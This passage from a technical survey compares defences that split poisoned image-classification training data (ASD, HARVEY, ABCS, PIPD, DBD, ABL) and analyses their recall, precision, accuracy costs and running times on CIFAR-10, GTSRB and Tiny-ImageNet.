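7. Discard the remaining suspects and train a new model on the kept set for 100 epochs.

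The first split is crude. Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned 10% of the set, or 5,000 images, so at least 80% of the 25,000 images in the first suspect set were clean. A model trained on them learns a lot about real objects as well as the trigger. Each new round trains the model on the images it already fits best, and the share of poisoned images among them rises. In a test with the Blend attack, the split settled after about ten rounds.

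The unlearning in the third step speeds up this concentration. Raising the loss on ordinary ships and frogs in the kept set also raises it on similar clean images in the suspect set. The trigger is absent from most of the kept set, so the loss on poisoned images stays low. Without this step, clean accuracy fell from about 93% to 88% under Blend and to 81% under IAB and WaNet. The ASR rose from about 1% to 7.2% for IAB and 8.1% for WaNet. Accuracy suffered more because a reference model that still recognises ordinary objects gives many clean images a low loss, so they end up among the suspects.

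Unlearning is unstable, however, because it pushes up a loss that has no upper limit, and the model can collapse. HARVEY therefore unlearns for only one epoch per round, multiplies the loss by 0.01 and skips images that the reference model already gets wrong. When training on suspects, it also uses ABL's sign-flipping loss, with a threshold of 0.01, to discourage the model from memorising the clean images that remain in the suspect set. Some classes would otherwise disappear from the training subset as the poison becomes concentrated, so Zhao and Wressnegger top up every class to at least 1% of its original size.

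The sixth step corrects a side effect of specialisation. A reference model that has learned little except the backdoor is strongly biased towards the target class. If that class is "cat", real cats also get a low loss, and most of them end up in the suspect set. A final model trained without them has poor accuracy. The sixth step recovers them using the reference model from the first round, which is less specialised and whose losses still separate real cats from triggered images. When Zhao and Wressnegger used models from later rounds instead, such as round nine, accuracy fell. The ASR hardly changed, which is consistent with the step's purpose of recovering clean images.

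HARVEY is more sensitive to its settings than its results suggest. It split the data well when the threshold for training on suspects was below 0.015, but at 0.02, twice the default, it learned the IAB and WaNet triggers less well and sorted some of their images wrongly. Raising the unlearning factor from 0.01 to 0.015 or more either lowered accuracy or spoiled the split. As with ABL's threshold, a defender who doesn't know the attack cannot tune these settings to it. The number of epochs per round mattered less, and using six instead of ten made the split only slightly less precise.

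HARVEY took 0.95 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.52 hours for ordinary training. Its 20 rounds took less than twice as long as ordinary training because each round trains on a fraction of the data.

### Keeping only the informative images

ASD and HARVEY both need an extra step to recover clean images that the main split left out. ABCS, the defence in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, instead discards many clean images and tries to keep the useful ones. It builds on coreset selection, the search for a small subset of a dataset that trains a model about as well as the whole. Many selection methods favour images the model is still uncertain about. Once the model has learned the trigger, another image with it teaches the model very little, so poisoned images rank low even when the selection method was not designed to detect poison.

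Ordinary coreset selection is an unreliable defence, though. On CIFAR-10 with 5% Blend poison, coresets chosen by the model's uncertainty at a single point in training contained less poison than the full set, but the amount varied widely between runs. Towards the end of training, the model is confident about almost everything, and the difference between clean and poisoned images shrinks. EL2N, which adds up each image's prediction error over several epochs, was steadier and cut the ASR under Blend to 2–6%, but it failed against WaNet.

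ABCS also adds up a score over many epochs, but uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. Let p(c) be the probability that the model gives to class c for image x after epoch t. The entropy is

H(x, t) = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where the sum runs over all classes. It is zero when the model gives one class all the probability, and with ten classes it reaches its maximum of log 10, about 2.30, when all of them are equally likely. ABCS rescales the values in each epoch so that the least uncertain image gets 0 and the most uncertain gets 1:

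N(x, t) = (H(x, t) − min H) / (max H − min H)

The cumulative entropy is the average of these values over T epochs:

CENT(x) = (1/T) Σ N(x, t)

Suppose a poisoned image of a ship has rescaled entropies of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.02 in three successive epochs, and an image of a cat in poor light has 0.80, 0.50 and 0.04. By the third epoch the two values are nearly equal, but their averages are 0.12 and 0.45 because the model took longer to become sure of the cat.

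Entropy, unlike the loss, ignores the label. A ship image with a square has low entropy whether the model assigns nearly all the probability to "ship" or to "cat". Its entropy is high only while the model splits the probability between the two. This phase is presumably short for a strong trigger and longer for one that the model learns slowly, which would explain why WaNet needs the additional steps below.

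The full procedure is:

1. Train a model on the whole set for ten epochs as a warm-up. In each epoch, find the average rescaled entropy of the images that the model classifies correctly. The average of these ten figures is the threshold τ.
2. Count the images whose cumulative entropy over the warm-up is above τ. This number, s, will be the size of the kept set.
3. Train for another 40 epochs. In each one, first train on the whole set, then make the model partly unlearn the images with above-average entropy, and then add every image's new rescaled entropy to its running score.
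4. Keep the s images with the highest cumulative entropy over these 40 epochs.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the kept set.

The first two steps set the threshold τ automatically, so the defender does not have to guess the poisoning rate. The threshold is the average uncertainty of the images that the model has already learned. ABCS leaves out wrongly classified images, even those the model classifies with high confidence, because the model has not learned them yet.

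The unlearning in the third step widens the gap between clean and poisoned images, as it does in HARVEY, but by a gentler method. HARVEY pushes the loss upwards without a fixed end point. ABCS gives each uncertain image a softer label and trains the model towards it. With C classes and a smoothing factor ε, the target probability is 1 − ε + ε/C for the given label and ε/C for each of the others. The default ε is 0.9, so on CIFAR-10 the model should give "cat" a probability of 0.19 and each other class 0.09. The given label stays the most likely one, but the model becomes much less sure of it. The loss for this step is

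γ · CE(x, z) + Σ (θ − θ*)²

where z is the softened label, γ is 0.1 on CIFAR-10, and the sum runs over all the model's weights. It compares each weight θ with its value θ* before the unlearning, so the second term penalises large changes to what the model has learned. ABCS also lowers the learning rate to a tenth of its usual value for this step.

In tests on WaNet with fixed kept-set sizes, using cumulative entropy alone left some poison in the kept set. Adding the warm-up reduced it, and adding the unlearning reduced it further, while accuracy stayed the same. A smoothing factor that was too small weakened the unlearning and left more WaNet poison in the kept set. The evidence for rescaling the entropies is weaker, because with half the training set kept, rescaling raised accuracy by only 0.08 points under Blend and 0.20 under WaNet, less than the variation between runs.

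Across eight attacks, ABCS kept between 54% and 58% of CIFAR-10. Models trained on these subsets averaged 94.38% accuracy, against 94.41% for undefended models trained on everything. ASD without its fourth step also keeps the labels on half the images, but it reaches only about 80% accuracy. The two experiments also differ in poisoning rate and training procedure, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of selection alone, but it fits the earlier point that unusual images are harder to replace than easy ones. Dropping too many images still lowers accuracy. Under Blend, keeping 50% of the set by cumulative entropy gave an accuracy of about 94.7%, and keeping 30% gave about 90.9%.

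ABCS does not balance the classes in the kept set, because a balanced selection would be more likely to take poison from the target class. ASD drops its quotas in the third step for the same reason. The smaller kept set also shortens the final training. The whole defence took 0.97 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet.

### Two other ways to refine a split

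A defender can also refine a split without training a new model in each round. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, train one model with ABL's loss, then take the 1% of images with the lowest loss as a sample of the poison and the 20% with the highest loss as a sample of the clean data. Their method, PIPD, compares how the two samples activate the network's channels, each of which responds to a particular feature. For each channel, it takes the highest activation in the poisoned sample and subtracts the clean sample's mean activation plus three standard deviations. The channels with the largest differences in each layer are the most likely to respond to the trigger. PIPD adds up each image's activations on these channels and clusters the totals into a high group and a low one. Images in the low group join the clean sample,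 which gives a better estimate of normal activations for the next round, while the poisoned sample stays the same. The main experiments used eight rounds.

With 20% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, a single round of PIPD left the ASR at 99.8% for BadNets and 98.7% for Blend. A second round cut it to 0.5% for BadNets but only to 50.5% for Blend, and a third brought Blend down to 0.7%. Further rounds changed little. PIPD also tolerates a poor starting sample of poison. When Chen, Wu and Zhou filled up to 80% of that sample with clean images, the method still found at least 99.7% of the poison in all five attacks they tried. Using the highest activation probably helps here, because a few poisoned images are enough to produce a high maximum, whereas clean images would pull an average down. The clean sample lacks this protection, since a poisoned image that enters it stays there and makes high activations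 on the trigger's channels look more normal in later rounds.

*Bi-Perspective Splitting Defense* (BSD; Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines two splits based on different evidence and needs no seed samples. It uses the target label, which is easier to find than the poisoned images. In a dirty-label attack every poisoned image carries that label, so a defender who knew that "cat" was the target in the running example could trust the 42,500 images with other labels and would have to divide only the 7,500 labelled "cat". One split is based on what the pictures show, and uses open-set recognition, a technique for telling whether an image belongs to any of the classes a model was trained on. A model trained only on the nine other classes, for instance, should classify a ship with a square as a ship and a real cat as none of the nine. The other split uses loss statistics from an additional model,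 which Shen and colleagues call altruistic. BSD also aims to make full use of hard clean images. The content of a picture is useful evidence because it does not depend on how fast the network learns the trigger, but it would be of little use against clean-label poison, since those pictures do belong to the target class.

Shen and colleagues report that BSD beats earlier defences by more than 20% in average defence effectiveness rating (DER). DER adds the fall in ASR to 1, subtracts the fall in accuracy and halves the result. A defence that changes nothing scores 50%, and a perfect one scores close to 100%. If the 20% means percentage points, it corresponds to a 40-point difference in ASR between defences with equal accuracy. A lead that large implies some earlier defences failed completely against some attacks, so it does not show how BSD compares with an earlier defence on attacks that both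 can stop.

In *Backdoor Defense via Enhanced Splitting and Trap Isolation*, Yu et al. (2025) also combine two kinds of evidence, using several backdoored models and a benign one to split the data. This combines HARVEY's approach with ASD's.

### What each method has to assume

The four procedures with detailed steps above differ in what the defender must have at the start and in what must be true of the poison:

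| Method | Seed samples | Shares fixed in advance | Condition on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASD | Ten per class | Keeps half of the set from epoch 60 | A copy of the model can learn the trigger in one epoch |
| HARVEY | None | The first suspect set is half of the data | After 20 epochs, most poisoned images have a lower loss than most clean ones |
| ABCS | None | None | The model becomes sure of poisoned images sooner than of informative clean ones |
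| PIPD | None | Starting samples of 1% and 20% | Some poison is among the 1% of images with the lowest loss |

ASD needs some clean labelled images as seeds, but they do not have to come from the dataset under suspicion. Gao and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 seeds with 100 clean images from ImageNet. They first trained the model on these images with labels and on all of CIFAR-10 without labels, and then fitted only its last layer to the poisoned labels for one epoch. The resulting model was only about 52% accurate, with an ASR of about 9%. Starting from this model, ASD still reached more than 92% accuracy with an ASR below 4% for all four attacks tested. However, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both show everyday objects, and a defender with medical scans or malware files might not find such a convenient substitute.

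Choosing a fixed share means guessing the poisoning rate. If 5% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned and ASD keeps half the images as clean, at least 22,500 clean images remain in the suspect set. This is acceptable for ASD because it reuses the suspect images without their labels. HARVEY discards its suspects, so it fixes the share only in the first round. After that it cuts at C/2, and the size of the suspect set varies with the data. PIPD's 1% share is small enough for most attacks. Even if an attacker poisoned only 0.2% of the images and all of them had a very low loss, the poisoned images would make up a fifth of the starting sample, which is the smallest proportion of poison that Chen, Wu and Zhou tested.

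PIPD also assumes that the set contains poison, because its clustering step, like k-means, finds two groups even in clean data. Some defences can reduce accuracy even when there was no attack. In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, ordinary training on clean CIFAR-10 gave 94.6% accuracy, ABCS 94.8%, HARVEY 93.8% and ABL 83.4%. On clean Tiny-ImageNet, ABCS and HARVEY each lost 1 to 1.5 points, while ABL lost almost 25.

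The most important assumption is that the model learns poison early, because HARVEY, ABCS and PIPD have no trusted images to correct them if it is false. The Low Frequency attack, whose trigger is a smooth pattern without sharp edges, challenges this assumption. In the HARVEY paper's own tests on CIFAR-10, the attack's ASR against HARVEY averaged 39.6%, with a standard deviation of 51 points over five runs. Figures like these would result if HARVEY removed the backdoor almost completely in three runs and failed almost completely in the other two. On Tiny-ImageNet, the average ASR was 79.3%.

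A procedure that builds on its own results can be expected to succeed sometimes and fail at other times. If the first suspect set contains clearly more than its share of low-loss poison, each round specialises the reference model further in the backdoor. If it does not, the model specialises in something else, such as easy images of one class, and later rounds reinforce that. ABCS held the same attack to an average ASR of 3.0% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. It also begins by training on the whole poisoned set, but it never trains on its suspects alone. Each of its 40 selection epochs includes a pass over all the data, and each image's score is averaged over all 40, so an unlucky ranking in one epoch has little influence on the final split.

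## What should be done with the suspect part?

The size of the suspect set depends on the method. On CIFAR-10, ABL isolates 500 images and DBD sets aside 25,000. In its test with the Blend attack, HARVEY isolated about 7,200 images, 5,000 of them poisoned. The defender can discard the suspect images, keep them without their labels, or use them to train the backdoor out of the model.

### Discarding the suspects

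The simplest option is to delete the suspects and train a new model on the kept set. The model has to be new because nothing in the kept images contradicts the link between the square and "cat", so further training of the backdoored model leaves that link in place. Li and colleagues tested both approaches on CIFAR-10 with 10% BadNets poison, after isolating the most suspicious 20% of the images. When they continued to train the backdoored model on the remaining 80%, the ASR stayed at 99.1%. A network trained from scratch on those images had an ASR of 11.2% and an accuracy of 86.0%.

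The remaining 11.2% presumably comes from poisoned images that the isolation step missed. Discarding the suspect part does not counteract those images, so it depends on the isolation step having high recall.

Discarding the suspect part also removes any clean images in it. Under Blend, HARVEY discarded about 2,200 of the 45,000 clean images and reached 93.4% accuracy, against 94.0% with no defence. The effect on accuracy depends on how redundant the images in a dataset are. Under the same attack, ABCS kept 33% of GTSRB, 54% of CIFAR-10 and 82% of Tiny-ImageNet, and its accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of ordinary training on all three. A variant of its threshold kept only 49% of Tiny-ImageNet, and accuracy fell to 38.5%. GTSRB's traffic signs of one type look much alike, so a third of the images is enough for training. Tiny-ImageNet has only 500 images for each of its 200 varied classes,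 and far fewer of them are redundant.

### Keeping the pictures without the labels

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small number of labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. People usually use it because labels are expensive, but *DLP* (2024), another backdoor defence, uses it because the defender trusts only a few of the labels. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the square and changes the label to "cat", but the image is still useful as a picture of a ship.

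DBD uses a semi-supervised method from 2019 called MixMatch, which works roughly as follows:

1. Make two randomly altered copies of each unlabelled image, for example by shifting or flipping it, and average the model's predictions for them.
2. Sharpen the average, so that the likeliest class gets more of the probability. The result serves as a guessed label.
3. Blend random pairs of images, labelled and unlabelled, and blend their labels in the same proportion.
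4. Train the model on the blends, with a separate loss term for those that come mainly from unlabelled images.

If p(k) is the average probability of class k, the sharpened value is

p(k)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all classes and T is usually 0.5, which amounts to squaring each probability and rescaling. Suppose the model gives a ship with a square in the corner probabilities of 0.6 for "ship", 0.3 for "truck" and 0.1 for "cat". Sharpening changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The model then trains on the image mostly as a ship, square included, which weakens any link between the square and "cat".

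If the model has already learned the backdoor, the same procedure restores the false label that the defender removed. The model predicts "cat" for the ship, and the procedure sharpens that prediction and trains the model on it. Semi-supervised training can therefore work with many clean images among the suspects, but only if the kept set contains very little poison.

### The decoupling defence

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced DBD in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*. They observed that poisoned images form their own cluster in an ordinarily trained network, and attributed this to training the features and the final decision together from the labels. When the label "cat" shapes every layer, the network can learn features for the square and connect them to "cat" at the same time, so DBD trains the features separately from the final decision.

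**Learning features without labels.** DBD first removes every label and trains all layers except the last with SimCLR, a self-supervised method, for 1,000 epochs. SimCLR makes two heavily altered copies of each image, with different crops and colours, and trains the network to recognise that they belong together. For copies i and j of the same image, the loss is

−log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

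where s measures how similar two feature vectors are, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over every other copy k in the batch. The loss is low when i resembles j and nothing else. A small square is a poor clue for this task, because a crop often cuts it off. When Huang and colleagues plotted the resulting features, poisoned images lay among images of their true class, for both BadNets and a clean-label attack.

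DBD then freezes these features and fits only the final, linear layer to all the labels, including the poisoned ones. With these features, an image of a ship labelled "cat" tends to keep a high loss.

The half of the images with the lowest loss becomes the kept set. Huang and colleagues aim only to keep as much poison as possible out of this set, not to separate poisoned from clean data accurately.

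Finally, DBD unfreezes the whole network and trains it with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method, using images and labels from the kept half but only images from the other half.

Huang and colleagues tested shortened versions of this procedure on CIFAR-10, with 5% poison, or 2.5% for the clean-label attack:

| Version | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.1–94.9% | 98.3–100% |
| Full procedure, but with features learned from the labels | 81.9–93.7% | 98.4–100% |
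| Self-supervised features, last layer fitted to all labels with cross-entropy | 80.3–82.3% | 5.2–12.2% |
| The same, with symmetric cross-entropy | 81.2–82.3% | 5.1–7.1% |
| The same, with the last layer then tuned on the kept half | 77.4–78.9% | 1.4–5.9% |
| Full procedure | 91.2–92.4% | 0.3–1.7% |

The self-supervised features are essential, since the backdoor survived almost intact without them. Huang and colleagues argue that no backdoor can form with these features, even though the last layer trains on poisoned labels. Their own results give some reason to doubt this, because the ASR in the third row is 5–12%, whereas a model with 82% accuracy whose errors fell evenly on the other nine classes would have an ASR of about 2%.

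The false labels themselves could explain part of the excess. In the running example, 2,500 poisoned images from nine classes are labelled "cat", which is about 278 of the 5,000 images in each of those classes. Even a linear layer that could not detect the square would learn that roughly one ship in eighteen is a "cat", and would classify some borderline ships as cats.

But the clean-label attack, which has no false labels, also reached 5.9%. This suggests the features still hold a trace of the trigger. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features, so it can learn the trigger from a single feature that responds faintly to the square. If thousands of images with that response are all labelled "cat", training the layer gives weight to that feature. With cross-entropy, the ASR was higher for Blend (12.2%) and WaNet (9.5%) than for the two patch attacks (5.2% and 5.9%), as one would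 expect if cropping removes a corner patch more reliably than a pattern that covers the whole image.

Symmetric cross-entropy halved the figure for Blend, probably because it pushes the model less to fit labels that look implausible, many of which are poisoned here. DBD then trains the whole network further, including the last layer. The full procedure was about 13 points more accurate than tuning only the last layer on the kept half, but it added the unlabelled pictures and unfroze the other layers at the same time, so the experiment doesn't isolate the pictures' contribution. Other teams have measured far higher attack success rates for DBD.

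### Do the unlabelled pictures help?

Zhao and Wressnegger made a more direct comparison. They took HARVEY's finished split of CIFAR-10 and either discarded the suspects or kept them as unlabelled images for MixMatch:

| Attack | Accuracy, discarded | Accuracy, unlabelled | ASR, discarded | ASR, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.34% | 92.36% | 0.56% | 0.07% |
| Blend | 93.37% | 94.12% | 0.58% | 0.22% |
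| IAB | 93.11% | 92.87% | 0.77% | 0.16% |
| WaNet | 93.56% | 92.44% | 1.22% | 0.48% |

Keeping the pictures lowered the ASR every time, as expected if the model learns to classify a ship with a trigger as a ship. The gain has little practical value, because an ASR near 1% is already about what a model without a backdoor would have. Accuracy rose only under Blend. It fell by about a point under BadNets and WaNet, and slightly under IAB. When the same researchers later repeated HARVEY five times per attack, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.5 points, so the loss under IAB could be chance.

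Semi-supervised training also took six times as long as ordinary training. HARVEY's final training stage normally takes about 0.42 hours on CIFAR-10, so with semi-supervised training the whole defence would take roughly three hours instead of one.

The unlabelled pictures could add little here because discarding the suspect set removed only about 5% of the clean images under Blend, IAB and WaNet, and 9% under BadNets. If a method puts half the dataset in the suspect set, discarding it would remove tens of thousands of clean images, including most of the unusual ones, and recovering something from them would justify a longer training run.

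### Poison that needs no label

Removing the labels leaves the attacker's pictures in the training set, and the model then labels them itself. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021), Nicholas Carlini studied attackers who exploit this by tampering only with unlabelled data.

An attacker could, for instance, add a series of unlabelled images that change gradually from a real, labelled image of a cat into a particular image of a ship. The model predicts "cat" for the images closest to the real cat and trains on those predictions. This makes it more likely to predict "cat" for the next images in the series, and eventually for the ship. Removing suspicious labels doesn't stop this attack, because the added images have no labels.

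Huang and colleagues left attacks on semi-supervised and self-supervised learning out of their study, arguing that such attacks also require control over other parts of training, such as the loss. But an attack that only adds a series of unlabelled images doesn't require that control. An attacker who can add images to the training set might even be able to choose which ones DBD uses without labels, by giving them obviously wrong labels. Such images get a high loss, so DBD would probably put them in the suspect half, drop their labels and keep the images.

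The low attack success rates in the table above come from attacks designed for labelled data, so they are weak evidence about this threat. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) proposes a defence against backdoors in semi-supervised learning. A defender who discards the suspect images avoids the problem, at least for the images that the split catches.

### Unlearning the suspects

ABL, which isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss after 20 epochs, uses them against the backdoor. For the remaining 80 epochs its loss is

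(average loss on the kept set) − (average loss on the suspect set)

Training lowers the loss on kept images and raises it on suspects. If a suspect image shows a ship with a trigger square and is labelled "cat", raising its loss lowers the probability the model assigns to "cat". Every poisoned image shares the same link between trigger and label, so breaking that link on a few hundred of them should break it for the rest.

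This works even though most of the poison may remain in the kept set. In the running example, even if all 500 suspects were poisoned, 2,000 poisoned images would remain among the 49,500 that ABL keeps. Each term in the loss is an average over its own set, so one suspect counts as much as 99 kept images. Poisoned images make up only 4% of the kept set but all of the suspect set, so the pressure to unlearn the square is about 25 times as strong as the pressure to learn it.

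Li and colleagues tested Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) with half of CIFAR-10 poisoned and only 1% of the training images isolated. ABL cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 5.0% for BadNets, and to between 16% and 27% for three other attacks. With 70% poisoned, the ASR was still 5.0% for BadNets but stayed above 60% for Blend and a dynamic-trigger attack. In the 50% test, discarding the 500 isolated images would have left more than 24,000 poisoned ones in the training set.

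Changing the suspect images' labels was less effective. In the BadNets experiment with 20% of the images isolated, shuffling their labels left an ASR of 30.2%, and softening them left it at 99.8%. Li and colleagues list ABL at 3.0% in the same comparison. However, its ASR and accuracy are identical to those in their main experiment, where ABL isolated 1% of the images, so the ABL result may not be from a test with 20% isolated.

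Unlearning has a serious drawback when clean images are among the suspects. Suppose 100 of the 500 suspects are clean images of cats. They make up 20% of the suspect average, while the 4,900 cats in the kept set make up about 10% of the kept average. Training then pushes the model away from the label "cat" on such images more strongly than it pushes the model towards it. The cats that ABL catches are likely to be typical ones, which share many features with the rest of the class. Discarding 100 typical cats would barely affect the model, since thousands of similar ones remain, but unlearning them damages its ability to recognise the others.

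As Li and colleagues raised the isolated share from 1% towards 20%, both the attack success rate and the clean accuracy fell. Shares below 5% worked reasonably well against all six attacks they tried.

The implementation Zhao and Wressnegger describe is gentler than the formula. It first trains the model on the other 99% of the data, then unlearns the suspect samples for only five epochs at a low learning rate. This reduces but does not eliminate the damage from unlearning clean samples that were wrongly flagged.

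### The cost when nothing was poisoned

A defence will often run on clean data, where every suspect is a mistake. The full results of the clean-data tests in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* include DBD and V&B, a 2023 defence that also finishes with semi-supervised training:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | ABL | DBD | V&B | HARVEY | ABCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.64% | 83.42% | 92.32% | 94.16% | 93.80% | 94.77% |
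| GTSRB | 98.36% | 91.79% | 93.38% | 92.50% | 97.95% | 98.12% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 62.22% | 37.46% | 51.81% | 58.87% | 60.86% | 61.19% |

HARVEY and ABCS discard the suspect images, and they lost the least accuracy on GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet. The two researchers who ran these tests also developed both methods, but the result is plausible because the images these methods rank as most suspicious are easy ones, which a model can most easily be trained without.

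DBD lost over ten points on Tiny-ImageNet. It always removes the labels from the half of the images with the highest loss, which leaves an average of 250 labelled images per class. The removed labels include those of the hard images, which are the most useful for training. V&B lost less on Tiny-ImageNet but almost six points on GTSRB, so semi-supervised training doesn't reliably make up for missing labels.

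ABL loses the most accuracy on all three datasets, as expected of a method that unlearns clean images. But Li and colleagues found much smaller drops in their own tests on clean data, from 89.1% to 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.9% to 96.4% on GTSRB. Both teams isolated 1% of the images and set the loss threshold to 0.5. Li and colleagues used a smaller network on CIFAR-10, and in the later tests ABL's accuracy on that dataset had a standard deviation of more than three points over five runs, so the method seems sensitive to the details of training. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from the first 20 epochs, when ABL deliberately stops the training loss on clean images from falling too far. Neither team separated that effect from the unlearning.

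### Running time

Zhao and Wressnegger timed the defences on a single graphics card. The figures are in hours and include D-ST, which also uses a long semi-supervised stage:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | ABL | HARVEY | D-ST | DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.76 | 19.25 |
| GTSRB | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 1.43 | 16.21 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 3.19 | 3.48 | 5.68 | 10.59 | 114.13 |

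Unlearning takes the least time because ABL continues with the model it already has. The text of the HARVEY paper calls HARVEY slightly faster than ABL, but these measurements show the reverse. HARVEY spends a little over half its time on the split, and its final training on CIFAR-10 is faster than ordinary training because the kept set is smaller.

DBD takes 37 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10, and nearly five days on Tiny-ImageNet. In the later ABCS tests, the ratio on CIFAR-10 was only 12, mainly because ordinary training was slower in that set-up, at 1.47 hours. DBD still took almost 18 hours. The 1,000 epochs of self-supervised learning account for much of DBD's running time, so a defender who wants to reuse suspect images without labels doesn't have to spend that long. Running MixMatch on HARVEY's split would add about two hours.

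## How accurate is the split, and how much error can retraining tolerate?

A split can miss poisoned images, which can bring the backdoor back, or set aside clean images by mistake, which can lower accuracy. Recall measures the first error and precision the second.

Recall and precision, together with the poisoning rate, also determine the residual poison rate. For N images with poisoning rate ρ, recall R and precision P:

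- the kept set contains (1 − R)ρN poisoned images;
- the suspect set contains RρN/P images, clean and poisoned together;
- the residual poison rate is (1 − R)ρ / (1 − Rρ/P).

The residual poisoning rate in the kept set is lower than the original rate ρ only if the precision P is greater than ρ. If the two are equal, the split does no better than choosing suspects at random. If P is less than ρ, the kept set is more heavily poisoned than the original data.

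### Two splits of the same data

The Blend attack on CIFAR-10 shows how far apart two splits can be. Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned 5,000 of the 50,000 images and trained a ResNet-18 with each defence. Their percentages give these approximate counts:

| | DBD | HARVEY |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect set | 25,000 | 7,160 |
| Poisoned images caught | 2,097 | 5,000 |
| Clean images set aside | 22,903 | 2,160 |
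| Kept set | 25,000 | 42,840 |
| Poisoned images missed | 2,903 | 0 |
| Recall | 41.94% | 100% |
| Precision | 8.39% | 69.79% |
| Residual poison rate | 11.61% | 0% |
| ASR | 99.91% | 0.58% |
| Clean accuracy | 90.27% | 93.37% |

DBD keeps the half of the data with the lowest loss. That half contained about 2,900 poisoned images, more than the about 2,500 that a random half would have contained. HARVEY discarded all the poisoned images, but about 30% of the images it discarded were clean.

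On Tiny-ImageNet, DBD's split was almost exactly backwards. With BadNets, it caught only about 45 of 10,000 poisoned images, so 19.9% of the half it kept as clean was poisoned, close to the maximum possible 20%. Zhao and Wressnegger attribute the failure to the difficulty of learning the ordinary task, which leaves the losses of clean and poisoned images interleaved. But interleaved losses would give a recall near 50%, and DBD's was near zero. It is more likely that the model had already learned the trigger, which gave the poisoned images the lowest losses.

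### Scores that can mislead

Recall can be high simply because the suspect set is large. On GTSRB with WaNet, D-ST caught 80% of the poisoned images by setting aside 80% of all images. Its precision was 10%, the same as the poisoning rate, so the split was no better than chance. The final model had an ASR of 67%.

Some papers report the false positive rate, the share of clean images that a defence sets aside, instead of precision. A split beats chance only if its recall is higher than its false positive rate. In tests by Chen, Wu and Zhou, SCALE-UP, which looks for images whose predictions stay the same when their pixel values are multiplied, had an average recall of 40.6% and a false positive rate of 40.8%. DBD did worse than chance on IAB, with a recall of 21.5% and a false positive rate of 51.5%.

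The F1 score combines precision and recall into one figure:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

It gives both the same weight, which is a poor fit for this task. On CIFAR-10, D-ST scored 25.4% for Blend and 26.1% for WaNet, which makes the two splits look about equally good. But it caught 98.6% of the Blend poison, with a residual rate of 0.44%, and only 23.6% of the WaNet poison, with a residual rate of 8.31%.

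### What the lost clean images cost

HARVEY's results suggest that losing a moderate amount of clean data has little effect on accuracy. Across BadNets, Trojan, Blend, IAB and WaNet, it discarded between about 1,700 and 4,000 of the 45,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. The ResNet-18 models trained on the rest ranged from 0.6 points less accurate than undefended ones to 0.4 points more accurate. Accuracy was not closely related to the number of clean images lost. HARVEY discarded the most under BadNets, and that model was only 0.5 points less accurate.

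Accuracy fell somewhat more on WRN16-1, a smaller network. It fell by 1.2 points under WaNet, where HARVEY discarded about 5,000 clean images, or 11%, and by 1.5 points under IAB, where HARVEY discarded about 4,400.

A more precise split can therefore recover little accuracy, at least on CIFAR-10 and for defences that discard easy images. Chen, Wu and Zhou report that PIPD set aside no clean images for six of seven attacks. Its models averaged 94.5% accuracy over nine attacks, compared with 94.0% without a defence. It makes sense for a defender who discards the suspected images to accept many wrongly flagged ones to catch a little more poison.

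### How much poison can stay behind

We can also use Zhao and Wressnegger's figures to compare the poison that a split missed with the backdoor in the final model. The rows below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ordered by residual rate. They leave out the clean-label attack because its published rates imply twice as many poisoned images as the paper's description of the attack.

| Defence and attack | Poisoned images missed | Residual poison rate | ASR |
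|---|---|---|---|
| HARVEY, Trojan | 9 | 0.02% | 0.93% |
| D-ST, Trojan | 23 | 0.05% | 0.22% |
| HARVEY, WaNet | 73 | 0.17% | 1.22% |
| D-ST, Blend | 70 | 0.44% | 55.48% |
| D-ST, IAB | 538 | 1.34% | 22.00% |
| DBD, WaNet | 708 | 2.83% | 15.27% |
| DBD, BadNets | 727 | 2.91% | 14.65% |
| D-ST, WaNet | 3,819 | 8.31% | 99.72% |
| DBD, Trojan | 2,221 | 8.88% | 99.99% |
| DBD, IAB | 2,895 | 11.58% | 83.23% |
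| DBD, Blend | 2,903 | 11.61% | 99.91% |

At residual rates of up to about 0.2%, the attack success rate (ASR) was around 1%, which is normal for a model without a backdoor. At rates above 8%, the backdoor worked. Between these rates, the ASR was only loosely related to the number of missed images. With about 70 missed images, it was 55% under Blend and 1% under WaNet, while with more than 500 under IAB it was only 22%.

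The D-ST rows deserve some caution. Zhao and Wressnegger set the method to label 20% of the data clean, or 10,000 images, but the published rates imply kept sets of roughly 16,000 to 46,000. D-ST also trains its feature layers on the suspect images, so the 70 missed Blend images may not have produced the backdoor alone. HARVEY and ABCS train the final model only on the kept set, so they are better evidence of what retraining can tolerate. In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, ABCS kept 50 to 60 poisoned images under both WaNet and Low Frequency, a residual rate of 0.2%. The ASR was 0.9% for WaNet and 3.0% for Low Frequency.

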